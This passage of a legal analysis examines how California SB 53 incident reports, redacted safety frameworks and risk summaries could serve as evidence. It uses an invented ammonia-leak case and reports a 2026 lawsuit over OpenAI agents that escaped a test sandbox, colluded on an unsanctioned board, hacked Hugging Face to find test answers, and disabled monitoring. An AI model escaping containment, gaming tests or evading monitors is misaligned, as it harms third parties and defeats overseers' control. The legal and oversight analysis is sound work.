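Larkfield would try hardest to exclude the sentence blaming a technician, and might argue that it falls under the rule on subsequent remedial measures. Under the California Evidence Code's *§ 1151* (1965), a plaintiff cannot use a precaution taken after an event to prove negligence or culpable conduct, if taking it earlier would have made the event less likely. The drafters worried that people would put off repairs if juries could treat a repair as an admission of fault.

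The rule plainly covers the sentence about shutting the connection and requiring an employee's approval. The judge would probably have Duarte's lawyers black it out.

Duarte could not easily get around the rule by offering the sentence for another purpose. In the California Court of Appeal's *McIntyre v. Colonies-Pacific, LLC* (2014), the owner of a shopping center hired a security patrol after robbers beat a jeweler and tied up his daughter in his shop there. According to the law firm Haight Brown & Bonesteel (2014), the family argued that they were offering evidence of the patrol to show what had caused the robbery, not to prove negligence. The trial judge excluded it anyway, and the family lost its appeal. Duarte could still call an expert to testify that requiring an employee's approval was cheap and practical before March 3. If Larkfield's witnesses testified that it was impossible,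 she would have a good argument for using the change to contradict them.

The sentence about the filter is different because it records a finding that someone set the filter wrongly, not a repair. The treatise chapter *§ 13.03 "Remedial Measures" Defined* says that courts generally do not count post-accident reviews or studies as remedial measures, although they do count disciplining or dismissing the employee responsible. The wording of section 1151 also supports Duarte, because it covers measures that would have made the event less likely "if taken previously," and Larkfield could not have investigated the leak before it happened.

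In federal court, SB 53's duty to report would help her too, because it means Larkfield did not volunteer its incident report. In the Bali case, Pan Am argued that a Federal Aviation Administration report on the airline, begun five days after the crash, was a remedial measure. The Ninth Circuit disagreed because the law had obliged Pan Am to cooperate. It reasoned that the federal rule exists so that companies will not avoid safety improvements for fear that they will be used in court, and that admitting a report the company did not volunteer does not punish it for improving safety.

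It is less certain that a jury could see an internal investigation that Larkfield chose to run. The Ninth Circuit left open whether post-accident studies in general count as remedial measures, noting that lower courts disagreed. Three years earlier, in *Maddox v. City of Los Angeles*, which Open Casebook's *The Second Exception to the General Rule* reproduces, the court upheld a judge's refusal to let jurors hear a police officer's statements from a disciplinary proceeding. The officer had used a choke hold on a man who died, and had admitted breaking city policy. Massachusetts goes further than most places and excludes the results of a defendant's own accident investigation, under the rule described in the Commonwealth of Massachusetts' *Section 407. Subsequent remedial measures* (2026).

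### The February incident and other earlier events

The sentence about February 11 may be the most valuable in the report because it suggests that Larkfield knew, or should have known, three weeks before the leak that the model could get out through that connection.

California courts admit evidence of other accidents to prove a defect, knowledge or cause, if the circumstances are similar and not too remote. In the Supreme Court of California's *Ault v. International Harvester Co* (1974), the plaintiff was a passenger in a Scout vehicle that fell into a canyon, and he blamed metal fatigue in its aluminum gear box. The court allowed his experts to testify about an earlier accident and a later one, because the gear boxes in all three vehicles were made of the same aluminum and the experts traced each failure to metal fatigue.

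Larkfield would say that its February 11 incident was different because the model reached a website instead of industrial equipment and nobody was hurt. That argument is weak if Duarte offers the incident only to prove notice. California courts require less similarity for that purpose, and the incident should have alerted a careful company that the filter was letting the model out. If she offers it to prove that the filter was also set wrongly on March 3, a judge would want evidence of closer similarity, such as logs showing the same setting on both dates.

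Developers often retrain and update their models, which makes it harder to judge whether two incidents are similar. In *Ault*, the experts' evidence focused more on the properties the gear boxes shared than on the accidents themselves, and a judge could take the same approach here. If the filter failed both times, Larkfield's update to the model between the incidents hardly matters, but the update could matter a great deal if the cause was the model's tendency to look for ways out.

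Formal reports of earlier near misses will be rare, because a developer normally has to report a near miss only if the model deceived the developer to get around controls. But CounselStack's text of SB 53 encourages developers to report incidents involving models below the frontier threshold, so a developer might have filed a report about a smaller predecessor. For most near misses, a plaintiff will still have to rely on logs and internal messages.

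Hearsay is less of a problem when a plaintiff offers an earlier document to prove notice, because its contents need not be true. If a customer had emailed Larkfield in January to warn that the model was probing outside systems, Duarte could use the email to show that the company had been warned. A similar accident in May could help her prove a defect or a cause, but not what Larkfield knew in March.

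### Internal use and claims about defective products

The "Yes" answer on internal use helps Duarte because it means Larkfield was running the model itself and cannot blame a customer for setting it up badly. But it may prevent her from claiming strict liability, under which a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if it was careful. The Supreme Court of California described strict liability as a manufacturer's liability for "placing a defective product on the market," and Larkfield had not put this model on the market. It is also unsettled whether an AI model counts as a product.

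If the warehouse had bought the model from Larkfield, a strict liability claim would have a better chance, and in a California court the jury could hear about the fix. Three years after the crash in *Ault*, International Harvester switched the gear box from aluminum to malleable iron, and the trial judge let the jury hear about the change. The jury found for the passenger, and the California Supreme Court affirmed. It held that section 1151 applies only to negligence and culpable conduct, which a strict liability plaintiff does not have to prove. The court thought a mass producer was unlikely to leave a product unimproved, and risk many more lawsuits, just to keep evidence from one jury.

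In *Schelbauer v. Butler Manufacturing Co.* (1984), the Supreme Court of California extended this exception to warnings. An ironworker slipped on an oily roofing panel and fell 25 feet, and the manufacturer later added a warning to its information for dealers. If Larkfield added a warning to its user instructions after a customer's accident, a jury could hear about that too.

Dissenting in *Ault*, Justice Clark pointed out that carmakers change hundreds of things in each new model, often to cut costs or increase sales. A jury that learns of only one change may wrongly treat it as an admission. This is a serious concern for AI developers, whose updates often have nothing to do with an accident. A California judge could still exclude evidence of a particular update as misleading, even in a strict liability case.

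Federal courts protect manufacturers more. The treatise chapter *§ 13.07 Strict Liability Cases* traces this protection to a 1997 amendment that extended Rule 407 to strict liability. A plaintiff now cannot use later safety measures to prove a product defect, a design defect, or the need for a warning, though a judge may allow them for other purposes, such as impeachment. Federal courts generally apply their own rules of evidence to state-law claims, even though they apply state privilege law. A developer facing a defective-product claim therefore has a reason to prefer federal court.

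Rule 407 does not automatically exclude evidence of every change. Lexplug's case brief on *Raymond v. Raymond Corp* describes changes made before the accident and repairs made afterwards by someone other than the manufacturer. The appeals court did not rely on Rule 407, but it let the trial judge exclude this evidence as potentially misleading. If the warehouse had put a password on its refrigeration controls after the leak, a federal judge would have a similar choice about that evidence.

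### Whether using the report is unfair

Larkfield's last objection is that the report is unfair. SB 53 required the company to write it within 15 days, before the engineers had finished investigating, and the lawyers had to be cautious about what counted as an incident. Jurors might also take the words "critical safety incident" as a finding by the state.

A judge has to consider this objection even though the report is relevant and has survived the hearsay objection. According to the official comment on California's hearsay rule, reproduced in training materials from the Contra Costa County Bar Association (2024), meeting a hearsay exception does not make evidence admissible for all purposes. The judge would decide the objection under the California Evidence Code's *§ 352* (1965), which covers undue prejudice and confusion, or under the similar Federal Rule 403.

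The developer will usually lose this argument. The California Supreme Court has said, in a passage quoted in the California Court of Appeal's *People v. Becerra* (2015), that the objection should fail unless the dangers "substantially outweigh" the evidence's value. Evidence is not unduly prejudicial just because it is damaging. According to a passage quoted in the California Court of Appeal's *People v. Bradford* (2015), "prejudicial" refers to evidence that stirs an emotional bias against the defendant and has very little to do with the issues. Larkfield's own account of how its model got out is about the main issue in the case.

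A developer trying to exclude the report gains little by arguing that the law compelled it, because sections 1220 and 1222 do not require a party's statement to be voluntary. California also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. This rule may not cover every incident report, but its exception leaves developers room for honest early mistakes. A company that filed early can tell the jury what it learned later, and the jurors can decide how much weight to give the first version.

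The objection to the label "critical safety incident" is stronger. A judge could remove those words, or tell jurors that Larkfield chose to describe the event that way and that filing a report is not a finding of fault. Larkfield could also formally concede that its model opened the valve. Duarte would then have less need for the part of the report about the valve, and the judge might exclude it. Duarte would still need the February sentence to prove notice.

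These rulings depend heavily on the trial judge. The Ninth Circuit reviews them only for abuse of discretion and reverses only if a mistake affected a party's substantial rights, so it could uphold both rulings if two judges treated the same report differently.

### If Larkfield amends its report

Suppose that in April Larkfield's engineers conclude that the filter was set correctly and that the model had used an employee's password. If Larkfield chooses to file an amended report, Duarte can use both versions, because both are Larkfield's own statements.

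An old version of a document can be admissible even after it has been replaced. International Harvester wanted to use a passenger's complaint from an earlier trial because the complaint had blamed a drunk driver. The Supreme Court of California refused to allow this, partly because the passenger had not verified the complaint and nobody had shown that he had seen it or supplied the information in it. Larkfield could not make that argument about a report that its own compliance officer had filed.

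Larkfield cannot use the party admission rule to introduce its own amended report. If Duarte reads the first version to the jury, however, section 356 of the Evidence Code lets Larkfield introduce any other document needed to understand it, and federal courts have a similar rule. The amended report would probably qualify. But Larkfield might not want to use it, because a model that takes an employee's password could look worse to a jury than a badly set filter.

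### Reports from the public and the state's annual summary

A warehouse technician might also report the leak to Cal OES. The form for the public includes the same four items, although a technician would probably not know whether Larkfield was using the model internally. If Duarte offered the technician's report to prove what the model did, it would be hearsay, and not a party admission, because the technician does not speak for Larkfield. She should call the technician as a witness instead.

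A report filed by a member of the public before the leak would prove notice only if Larkfield knew about it. SB 53 does not provide for Cal OES to forward these reports to the developer, so Duarte would need evidence that someone had told the company.

Cal OES's annual summary of incidents would be even harder to use. The first summary is due on January 1, 2027, and a state register entry, California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, does not yet list it as filed. Larkfield's incident should appear in the summary due a year later, without the company's name.

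The summary is hearsay if Duarte offers it to prove what happened, and she cannot treat it as a party admission because Cal OES is not a party. Section 1280 of the California Evidence Code has an exception for official records, but a public employee must have made the record at or near the time of the event, and its sources and method of preparation must indicate that it is trustworthy. Cal OES could write the summary as much as a year after an incident and rely mostly on what developers told it.

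The federal exception is broader because it covers factual findings from a legally authorized investigation. Under this exception, the Ninth Circuit approved the use of the Federal Aviation Administration's report on Pan Am, including its evaluations. But that report came from an investigation of one airline, while the Cal OES summary combines reports from many companies. If Cal OES investigated the Stockton leak itself and published findings, a federal court would be more likely to admit them. Ziosi and colleagues treat the method of triaging incident information as a choice California makes in implementing the law, so it is unclear how often Cal OES will do more than review what companies send.

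Even if the hearsay rule did not bar the summary, it would prove little about Larkfield, because it gives no names and only aggregated information, so a judge could not compare the incidents with the leak. Duarte might do better to offer the January 2027 summary as evidence that developers had been warned. If it described models escaping from test networks, it could help show that a careful developer would have known about the danger by March. She would still need evidence that Larkfield had read it or should have.

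If the summary listed few incidents, Larkfield might also want to use it to argue that the danger was remote. Larkfield would face the same hearsay objection. A low count might also reflect SB 53's narrow definition more than the safety of the models. In the state's view, that definition left out the Hugging Face attack.

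## Unredacted safety frameworks and internal-use risk summaries

A developer can redact parts of its public safety framework and send Cal OES only a summary of the risk assessment of its internal models. A litigant who can show why the case depends on the withheld material can probably still get it. The developer's best defense is the trade secret privilege, which a judge can override. In most cases the likely result is a court order that lets the litigant's lawyers and experts read the text but not publish it.

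### What SB 53 lets a developer black out

The California Legislature allowed only redactions that are "necessary" to protect trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with federal or state law. Avoiding embarrassment and keeping a promise of confidentiality to a business partner are not permitted reasons.

Companies sometimes want to withhold more than SB 53 allows. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, lists reasons for redacting risk reports that include third-party contracts, personal privacy and "other confidential business information." Anthropic can use this longer list because the policy is voluntary. Its SB 53 document is a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, as the company explained shortly before the law took effect.

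SB 53 does not require any official to check whether a redaction is necessary. The developer decides, though the Attorney General could sue if the redactions were so extensive that the published version no longer met the law's requirements. A judge who later rules on the redacted text will therefore have no agency decision to defer to.

The redaction rule applies when a developer "publishes" a document, so it covers frameworks and transparency reports. Developers send their internal-use risk summaries to the state without publishing them, so the rule does not authorize redactions there. Developers have little need for that authority, since SB 53 does not list what a summary must contain and they can leave out a sensitive detail without marking the omission.

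### What a redaction notice gives a plaintiff

The notices that accompany redactions partly show a plaintiff's lawyer what to request, but some are more useful than others. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published under the company's voluntary policy, omits all of appendix 7.7, including its title, and explains this only in a footnote citing "public safety considerations." A second redaction has the same explanation but appears in a passage about requiring another employee's approval before anyone can access model weights, so someone suing over stolen weights would immediately know to request the missing text.

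Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 explains all its redactions in one general notice. The company withheld text that could increase the risk of misuse, or that would reveal commercially sensitive information "to a degree not justified by any commensurate public benefit." That test is sensible for publication, but a judge would ask how much a litigant needs the text, and a litigant can need it badly even if the public would gain little from it.

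A good request would identify each redaction by page or section and ask for the full text, any record of why the company made the redaction, and the names of outsiders who have seen the unredacted version. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed an unredacted copy of the sabotage report. Under its current policy, Anthropic asks outside reviewers to comment publicly on whether its redactions are reasonable and whether the hidden text matters to any disagreement they have with the report. A plaintiff could show such a comment to the judge to explain why a passage is important. Reviewers sign confidentiality agreements, but these do not defeat a subpoena.

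The reason a developer gives for a redaction also matters, because SB 53's grounds for redaction do not match the privileges a company can claim in court.

| Reason for the redaction | Privilege the developer can claim | Likely approach of a judge |
|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | Trade secret privilege, which is conditional | Weigh need, then consider a protective order |
| Cybersecurity | None, unless the text is also a trade secret | Restrict access, especially to unfixed weaknesses |
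| Public safety | None, unless the text is also a trade secret | Restrict access |
| National security | The state secrets privilege, but only the federal government can claim it | Hear from the government first |
| Compliance with other law | Depends on that law | Check whether that law allows disclosure in court |

A company that gave only "public safety" as its reason for redacting text could still claim later that the text was a trade secret, but the plaintiff would ask why the notice had not mentioned trade secrets.

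Some reasons for withholding text have no legal protection. For example, a document is not privileged just because it is preliminary. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which predates SB 53, is a redacted version of an internal document that also contained "preliminary analyses subject to ongoing refinement."

A plaintiff who looks only at the redactions will miss whatever the developer never wrote into its framework. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that companies' frameworks "sometimes lack quantitative thresholds." In May, OpenAI (2026) announced its SB 53 framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It has no redactions, but it describes dangerous capabilities mostly in words. It mentions preset performance levels that suggest a model may have reached a new tier of risk, but does not give the levels. Because OpenAI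 omitted them rather than redacting them, SB 53 does not require a notice.

The framework names other records a plaintiff could request. OpenAI has an AI Safety Incident Response Plan, which sets out how staff judge an incident's severity and whom they must tell. OpenAI also writes a justification for accepting a model's remaining risk, including the foreseeable conditions under which the justification might no longer hold. If one of those conditions occurred before someone was hurt, the justification could be among the most important documents in the case.

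### If the unredacted text has disappeared

SB 53's five-year retention rule gives a plaintiff limited help if a developer deletes redacted text early. The act's list of violations that carry a civil penalty does not expressly include a failure to keep records. The California Supreme Court also held in *Cedars-Sinai Medical Center v. Superior Court* (1998) that a party cannot bring a separate lawsuit against an opponent for destroying evidence, so the plaintiff has to ask for a remedy in the existing case.

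In a California court, the judge can impose sanctions, and section 413 of the Evidence Code lets jurors consider a party's willful suppression of evidence when drawing inferences. The main question is usually whether the party should have expected a lawsuit when it lost the material. The Court of Appeal held in *Victor Valley Union High School District v. Superior Court* (2023) that the duty to preserve evidence begins when litigation is probable or likely, not merely possible.

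Federal courts apply Rule 37(e) to lost electronic information. A judge can tell jurors to presume that the information was unfavorable to the party that lost it only if that party intended to deprive its opponent of it. According to the rule's official note, a separate legal duty to keep a record, such as SB 53's, does not necessarily mean that the party had to keep it for the lawsuit, and breaking that duty does not by itself prove that the party's efforts to preserve evidence were unreasonable.

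The five-year rule still helps a plaintiff in practice. The published notice proves that the text existed, and the statute makes it hard for the developer to excuse the loss as routine deletion. A developer that deleted the text after an accident would be in much more trouble. Five years is a minimum, and a developer that expects a lawsuit must keep the text even after the period ends.

The rule protects only the redacted information. It does not cover test results, drafts or staff messages about a threshold, so a plaintiff should write to the developer soon after an injury and ask it to preserve these records.

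### Applying the trade secret privilege to a hidden threshold

Section 1060 of California's Evidence Code lets the owner of a trade secret refuse to disclose it, unless the refusal would tend to conceal fraud or otherwise work injustice. The leading case on applying this rule is the Court of Appeal's *Bridgestone/Firestone v. Superior Court* (1992). The plaintiffs blamed an accident on a failed tire and wanted the secret formulas for its rubber. The trial judge ordered the company to produce them under a protective order, and the Court of Appeal reversed.

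Larkfield, the invented developer whose model caused an ammonia leak, illustrates the test. Suppose its published framework lets a model run commands without an employee's approval only if the model succeeds in fewer than a set number of 200 escape tests. Larkfield has blacked out the number, and its notice describes the redacted text as a numerical limit that is a trade secret. Maria Duarte, the injured warehouse worker, has learned in discovery that the model succeeded in 31 tests. Larkfield broke its own rule if the limit was 20, but if the limit was 40, it followed the rule and Duarte would have to argue that the rule was too lax.

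Larkfield goes first, because the party claiming the privilege has to prove that the information is a trade secret. It must show that the limit has economic value because competitors do not know it, and that the company has made reasonable efforts to keep it secret. SB 53's permission to redact does not prove either point. Larkfield could probably prove both for the 200 tests, which took money and skill to design, but a rival would gain little from learning the limit alone. Larkfield may have a better reason for secrecy, such as the risk that someone will train a model to score just under the limit, but that reason concerns safety, not economic value.

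If the judge accepts that the number is a trade secret, the burden moves to Duarte, who must show specifically that the number is relevant and necessary to prove a material part of her claim, and that it is reasonable to think it essential to a fair result. The tire plaintiffs failed here because their expert had not explained precisely why he needed the formulas to reach his conclusions. Duarte's expert can do better by explaining that, without knowing the limit, nobody can tell whether Larkfield followed its own rule. She would have more trouble getting the tests themselves unless she argued that they were badly designed.

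Larkfield then has to show why a protective order would not be enough. Either side can suggest an alternative to disclosure, but Larkfield has to prove that the alternative would not unduly burden Duarte and would leave the case as fairly balanced as disclosure would. The judge might accept an agreed statement that the model exceeded the limit, but should not accept a statement that Larkfield "complied with its framework", because Duarte could not check it.

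Duarte could also rely on the exception for fraud and injustice. Suppose the hidden number was 150, so a model could pass despite escaping in most of the tests. If Larkfield had told the public that its limit was strict, a judge would have good reason to deny the privilege for that number.

Federal courts don't recognize an absolute privilege for trade secrets. Under Rule 26(c) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the judge weighs the harm from disclosure against the requesting party's need for the material, and usually orders production but limits who can see it.

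### Who may read the text

Protective orders in technology cases often have several levels of confidentiality. Documents marked "confidential" usually go to the parties, their lawyers and their experts. Documents marked "attorneys' eyes only" go to outside lawyers and approved experts, but not to the parties themselves.

The stricter level matters most when the litigants are competitors. In *Brown Bag Software v. Symantec Corp.* (1992), the Ninth Circuit upheld an order that barred a software company's in-house lawyer from seeing a rival's trade secrets but let an independent consultant review them. Duarte, a warehouse worker, is no threat to Larkfield's business, so the company would have trouble explaining why she could not read the limit herself. If another AI company sued over an attack on its systems, its engineers might be both the people best able to understand the document and the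 people Larkfield most wants to keep from seeing it.

Judges use tighter rules for source code, and could adapt them to escape tests or security plans. Under the Northern District of California's model order for highly sensitive material, the producing party puts source code on a secured computer without internet access, in a secured room. The other side's experts read it there and can request paper copies of limited portions. OpenAI agreed to a similar arrangement for its training data in 2024, in a copyright suit by the novelist Paul Tremblay and other authors. The procedure is slow and expensive, especially for an injured person whose lawyer is paying the experts.

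Many people may already have read some of the text that a developer most wants to hide. Anthropic shares its final, unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees. It can do this without losing trade secret protection if it requires them to keep the contents confidential. But a developer with a similar practice would struggle to persuade a judge that also showing the reports to one expert, bound by a court order, is an unacceptable risk.

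If the same model injured someone else a month later, that person would have to make a new request or ask the judge to modify the protective order in Duarte's case. In *Foltz v. State Farm* (2003), the Ninth Circuit strongly favored giving litigants in related cases access to material that others had already obtained.

### Keeping the text secret at trial

A document is much harder to keep secret once a litigant uses it to argue the merits of a case, because the public has a right of access to trials and court records. The public has little right to see documents that the parties only exchange in discovery.

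In California courts, litigants cannot seal a record just by agreeing to. Under rule 2.550 of the California Rules of Court, the judge must find that an overriding interest outweighs public access and would probably be harmed without sealing, that the sealing order is narrow, and that nothing less restrictive would work. The rule does not apply to records filed with discovery motions, so Larkfield could keep its limit secret fairly easily while the parties argued about producing it, but would then face a stricter test at trial.

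Similarly, the Ninth Circuit held in *Center for Auto Safety v. Chrysler Group* (2016) that a party needs "compelling reasons" to seal documents filed with a motion that is more than tangentially related to the merits. Car owners had asked for an order making Chrysler warn drivers about an alleged power defect, and an advocacy group wanted to see the sealed papers. Protecting trade secrets is a standard compelling reason, but the company has to explain what harm publication would cause.

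In the Larkfield trial, the judge could let jurors see the number on paper while the lawyers refer to it aloud as "the limit." That would probably protect the company well enough without closing the courtroom. This narrow order would also make it easier for the public to follow the evidence that the model exceeded the limit, which may be what Larkfield finds most embarrassing.

### Internal-use risk summaries and the assessments behind them

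A litigant will usually have more success requesting an internal-use risk summary from the developer than from Cal OES. The state's need-to-know rule for these documents gives Cal OES a stronger argument for the official information privilege than it has for incident reports. The developer has its own copy and the assessment that the summary describes.

The developer might point out that lawmakers deliberately dropped the plan to make these assessments public, a change listed in a California Legislature bill analysis. But the final act has no provision letting developers withhold the assessments from a court.

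The assessment will often be more useful than the summary, because it should show what the company knew about its safeguards before anyone got hurt. Anthropic's risk report includes much of this material. For over 90% of employees, an AI monitor reviewed at least 10% of the code edits and system commands made by the company's coding assistant, and flagged about 10,000 cases a week. After automated filtering, a researcher read summaries of the remaining cases and about 20 full transcripts a week. The company reported that neither the monitors nor its employees had found actions that would contribute significantly to the dangers it was assessing. It also acknowledged that it had not evaluated how well its follow-up investigations would catch a misaligned model.

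If Larkfield had written something similar, Duarte could ask for the flagged cases from January and February. An assessment identifying the network filter as the main barrier and noting that nobody had tested it would be strong evidence that the company should have acted before March.

Even a detailed public account may omit something important. Anthropic's risk report relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members to conclude that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research, and stated that none of them thought the model met the threshold. METR, which drew on nonpublic material for its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), learned that one participant had never directly answered the question. It also noted that the lowest available answer covered any probability under 50%. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, partly because of other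 evidence, and expected Anthropic to correct its statement. A litigant who could compare an internal assessment with the version sent to the state might find similar or worse gaps.

SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk is not limited to published ones, so it should cover the internal-use risk summaries sent to Cal OES. A plaintiff cannot sue for the law's penalty, but could use a misleading summary to challenge the company's credibility.

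### When lawyers commission the assessment

A developer may try to protect its assessments from discovery by having a law firm commission them. Companies that suffered data breaches have tried this with reports by outside security investigators, but federal judges have often ordered them to produce the reports.

In 2020, a magistrate judge in Virginia ordered Capital One to hand over a report on a breach that exposed the data of about 100 million Americans. The bank's law firm had arranged for Mandiant, a security company, to investigate, but Capital One already had a contract with Mandiant for similar work. The bank also gave the report to about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountant. The district judge upheld the order because Capital One had not shown that the report would have been substantially different without the prospect of a lawsuit.

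The law firm Clark Hill lost a similar argument in Washington, D.C., in 2021. After hackers exposed information about a client, the Chinese businessman Guo Wengui, the firm claimed to have run one investigation for business purposes and a separate one for its lawyers. The judge found little evidence of two investigations. The only substantial report came from the one supposedly done for the lawyers, and the firm had shared it with its IT staff and the FBI. The report also gave advice on improving security, which the judge regarded as the work of a security expert, not a lawyer.

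Later that year, a federal judge in Pennsylvania ordered Rutter's, a chain of convenience stores, to produce an investigator's report on a suspected theft of payment card data. The investigation was meant to find out whether a breach had occurred, and the company's own witness did not know of anyone expecting lawsuits at the time.

These rulings do not bind California judges, but their reasoning works against a developer that wants to withhold routine risk assessments. The developer writes these assessments on a regular schedule, uses them to decide how to run its models and has to summarize them for the state, and it would do all this even if nobody ever sued. The breached companies at least had a specific event that was likely to lead to litigation, while most internal-use assessments come before any incident.

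Courts in the Ninth Circuit have been more willing to protect documents than these cases might suggest. In 2004, the court of appeals protected an environmental consultant's documents from a grand jury subpoena, even though he had prepared some of them to satisfy federal regulators. A lawyer had hired him because of a criminal investigation, and the court thought the legal and regulatory purposes were too closely connected to separate. In 2017, a federal judge in Santa Ana, California, protected a Mandiant report on a breach at Experian. Experian's outside lawyers had hired Mandiant to help them prepare for litigation, and they had not given the full report to the company's response team.

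After an incident, a developer could follow Experian's example by having engineers investigate and fix the problem as they normally would, while a separate team helped the lawyers prepare for a lawsuit. The developer could keep the separate team's analysis private, but Duarte could get the engineers' work and the underlying logs. This arrangement would do little to keep the quarterly assessments from before the accident private.

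In California courts, attorney-client privilege depends on the dominant purpose of a communication or relationship. In *Costco v. Superior Court* (2009), the state Supreme Court held that a judge generally cannot order a company to reveal a communication to decide whether it is privileged. If a developer can show it was seeking legal advice, its privilege claim may therefore be harder to challenge in state court than in federal court.

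Companies also involve lawyers in safety work for good reasons. OpenAI's legal department is responsible for overseeing updates to the company's framework and analyzes whether an incident triggers a reporting duty. A lawyer's advice on that question is probably privileged, but the decision whether to report is not.

If an assessment is privileged, sending the required summary to Cal OES should not waive the privilege. Under section 912 of the Evidence Code, a person waives the privilege by disclosing a significant part of a communication without coercion, but SB 53 requires large developers to send the summary.

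### The published framework at trial

A plaintiff can download the published framework, which is not privileged. It is easy to authenticate because it appears on the developer's own website, and the hearsay rule does not exclude it when the plaintiff offers it against the developer. Most of the dispute will be over its relevance and what it proves.

In *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), a case about a crash involving a police car, the California Supreme Court held that an employer's safety rules are admissible as evidence of what reasonable care required. The rules are not conclusive, because a company may choose rules stricter than the law demands. Jurors can decide that a company was careful even though it broke one of its rules.

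SB 53 may give a plaintiff a stronger argument, because it requires large developers to "comply with" their own frameworks. Section 669 of the Evidence Code presumes negligence when someone violates a statute and causes an injury of the kind the statute was designed to prevent, to a person it was designed to protect. Duarte could argue that Larkfield violated SB 53 by ignoring its own limit on escape tests. Larkfield would reply that SB 53 is about catastrophes, while its leak injured two workers. No appellate court has decided the question. A plaintiff's argument would be much stronger after a disaster on the scale SB 53 describes.

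Either argument needs a commitment specific enough for a jury to tell whether the company broke it. Anthropic's voluntary policy has a fairly concrete threshold for automated AI research, which a model meets if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. OpenAI promises in its framework to investigate and remedy potential incidents "as appropriate." A jury would have trouble deciding whether OpenAI had broken that promise without seeing its internal response plan.

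The plaintiff should use the version of the framework in force on the day of the accident. If Larkfield tightened it afterwards, the rule on subsequent remedial measures could keep the new version out of a negligence trial. A judge might also remove chapters on biological weapons, because they would frighten jurors and are irrelevant to a case about a refrigeration valve.

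## California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16, 2026, over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. This was the first state lawsuit over an AI agent attack. The state relies mostly on documents that SB 53 did not require. It draws on OpenAI's publications and on what the company told Bonta's office during an investigation. No court has ruled on the allegations.

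### The attack and the first accounts of it

The agents were supposed to be taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well an agent finds and exploits software flaws. OpenAI ran it in a sandbox, an environment meant to be cut off from outside systems. Hugging Face's investigators believe the agents guessed the site might hold the answers and went looking for them, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The investigators reconstructed about 17,600 actions the agents took between July 9 and July 13. They found that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed linked to tests of this kind.

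Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI published its first account on July 21. In August, METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored. On August 26, OpenAI said that several models were involved, primarily an internal research model running with reduced safeguards.

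State officials used these voluntary accounts to frame their own demands. On August 4, a coalition of state attorneys general (2026) asked OpenAI to preserve everything relating to the intrusion. That letter helps anyone who later accuses OpenAI of losing evidence, because the company could hardly claim that it did not expect a lawsuit after that date. Later that month, the Alabama Attorney General (2026) issued a subpoena that defined the intrusion partly by reference to OpenAI's blog post, which makes it hard for the company to object that the demand is vague.

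### Why there may be no incident report

Pho reported that, in the state's view, SB 53 did not require a report of the attack. The attack caused no known death, injury or billion-dollar damage, so it could qualify for reporting only as a case of a model deceiving its developer to get around controls.

A litigant arguing that OpenAI should have reported the attack could point out that the agents escaped their sandbox and coordinated through a channel that OpenAI had not approved. OpenAI would reply that escaping is not the same as deceiving the developer, and that the agents were trying to score better on a hacking test. SB 53's exclusion for behavior that an evaluation was designed to elicit fits poorly, since OpenAI designed the test to elicit hacking inside the sandbox, not attacks on another company. The litigant would probably have the most trouble meeting the requirement that the deception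 demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk.

A later disclosure may come closer to the definition. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The parties could still dispute whether the agents deceived anyone and how much danger this showed.

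No incident report about the attack has become public, but such reports are exempt from public records requests, so one may still exist. Bonta's lawyers can ask Cal OES for any report, and a private litigant can ask OpenAI.

Other SB 53 documents could still matter. Any internal-use risk summary from the spring of 2026 could show what OpenAI told the state about its models shortly before the attack. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, so his lawyers will want to compare the framework it published in May with what its staff did in July.

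If most serious incidents fall outside SB 53's definition, litigants will depend largely on what companies choose to publish. A blog post helps them in some ways, because it is available without a subpoena, can be much longer than the four items in an incident report, and counts as the company's own statement. But the company decides which events to describe and when, and SB 53's 15-day deadline does not apply. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that OpenAI and other AI firms have often disclosed agent breakouts weeks or months after they happened, and sometimes only after independent researchers found them.

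### The investigative subpoena

Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 30. In the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), he described it as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents involving the company.

An investigative subpoena lets the state demand documents before it has sued anyone. Sections 11180 and following of the Government Code give this power to the heads of state departments, including the Attorney General. A subpoena is generally valid if its subject is within the department's authority, the demand is reasonably definite and the documents are relevant to the inquiry, even without proof that anyone broke the law. If the company refuses, the department has to ask a superior court to enforce the subpoena.

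The state alleges that OpenAI has handed over only public information, "self-serving blog posts," and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it briefed the Attorney General's office several times (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*).

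Part of the difficulty may be the amount of material. By late September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations of unauthorized activity by its agents, according to Infobae's *OpenAI enfrenta una nueva citación judicial por los riesgos cibernéticos* (2026). It was reviewing about 50 petabytes of training and testing data, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, and expected the work to take months. This would support an argument that OpenAI did not yet have full answers, but it would not justify withholding a list of the incidents it already knew about.

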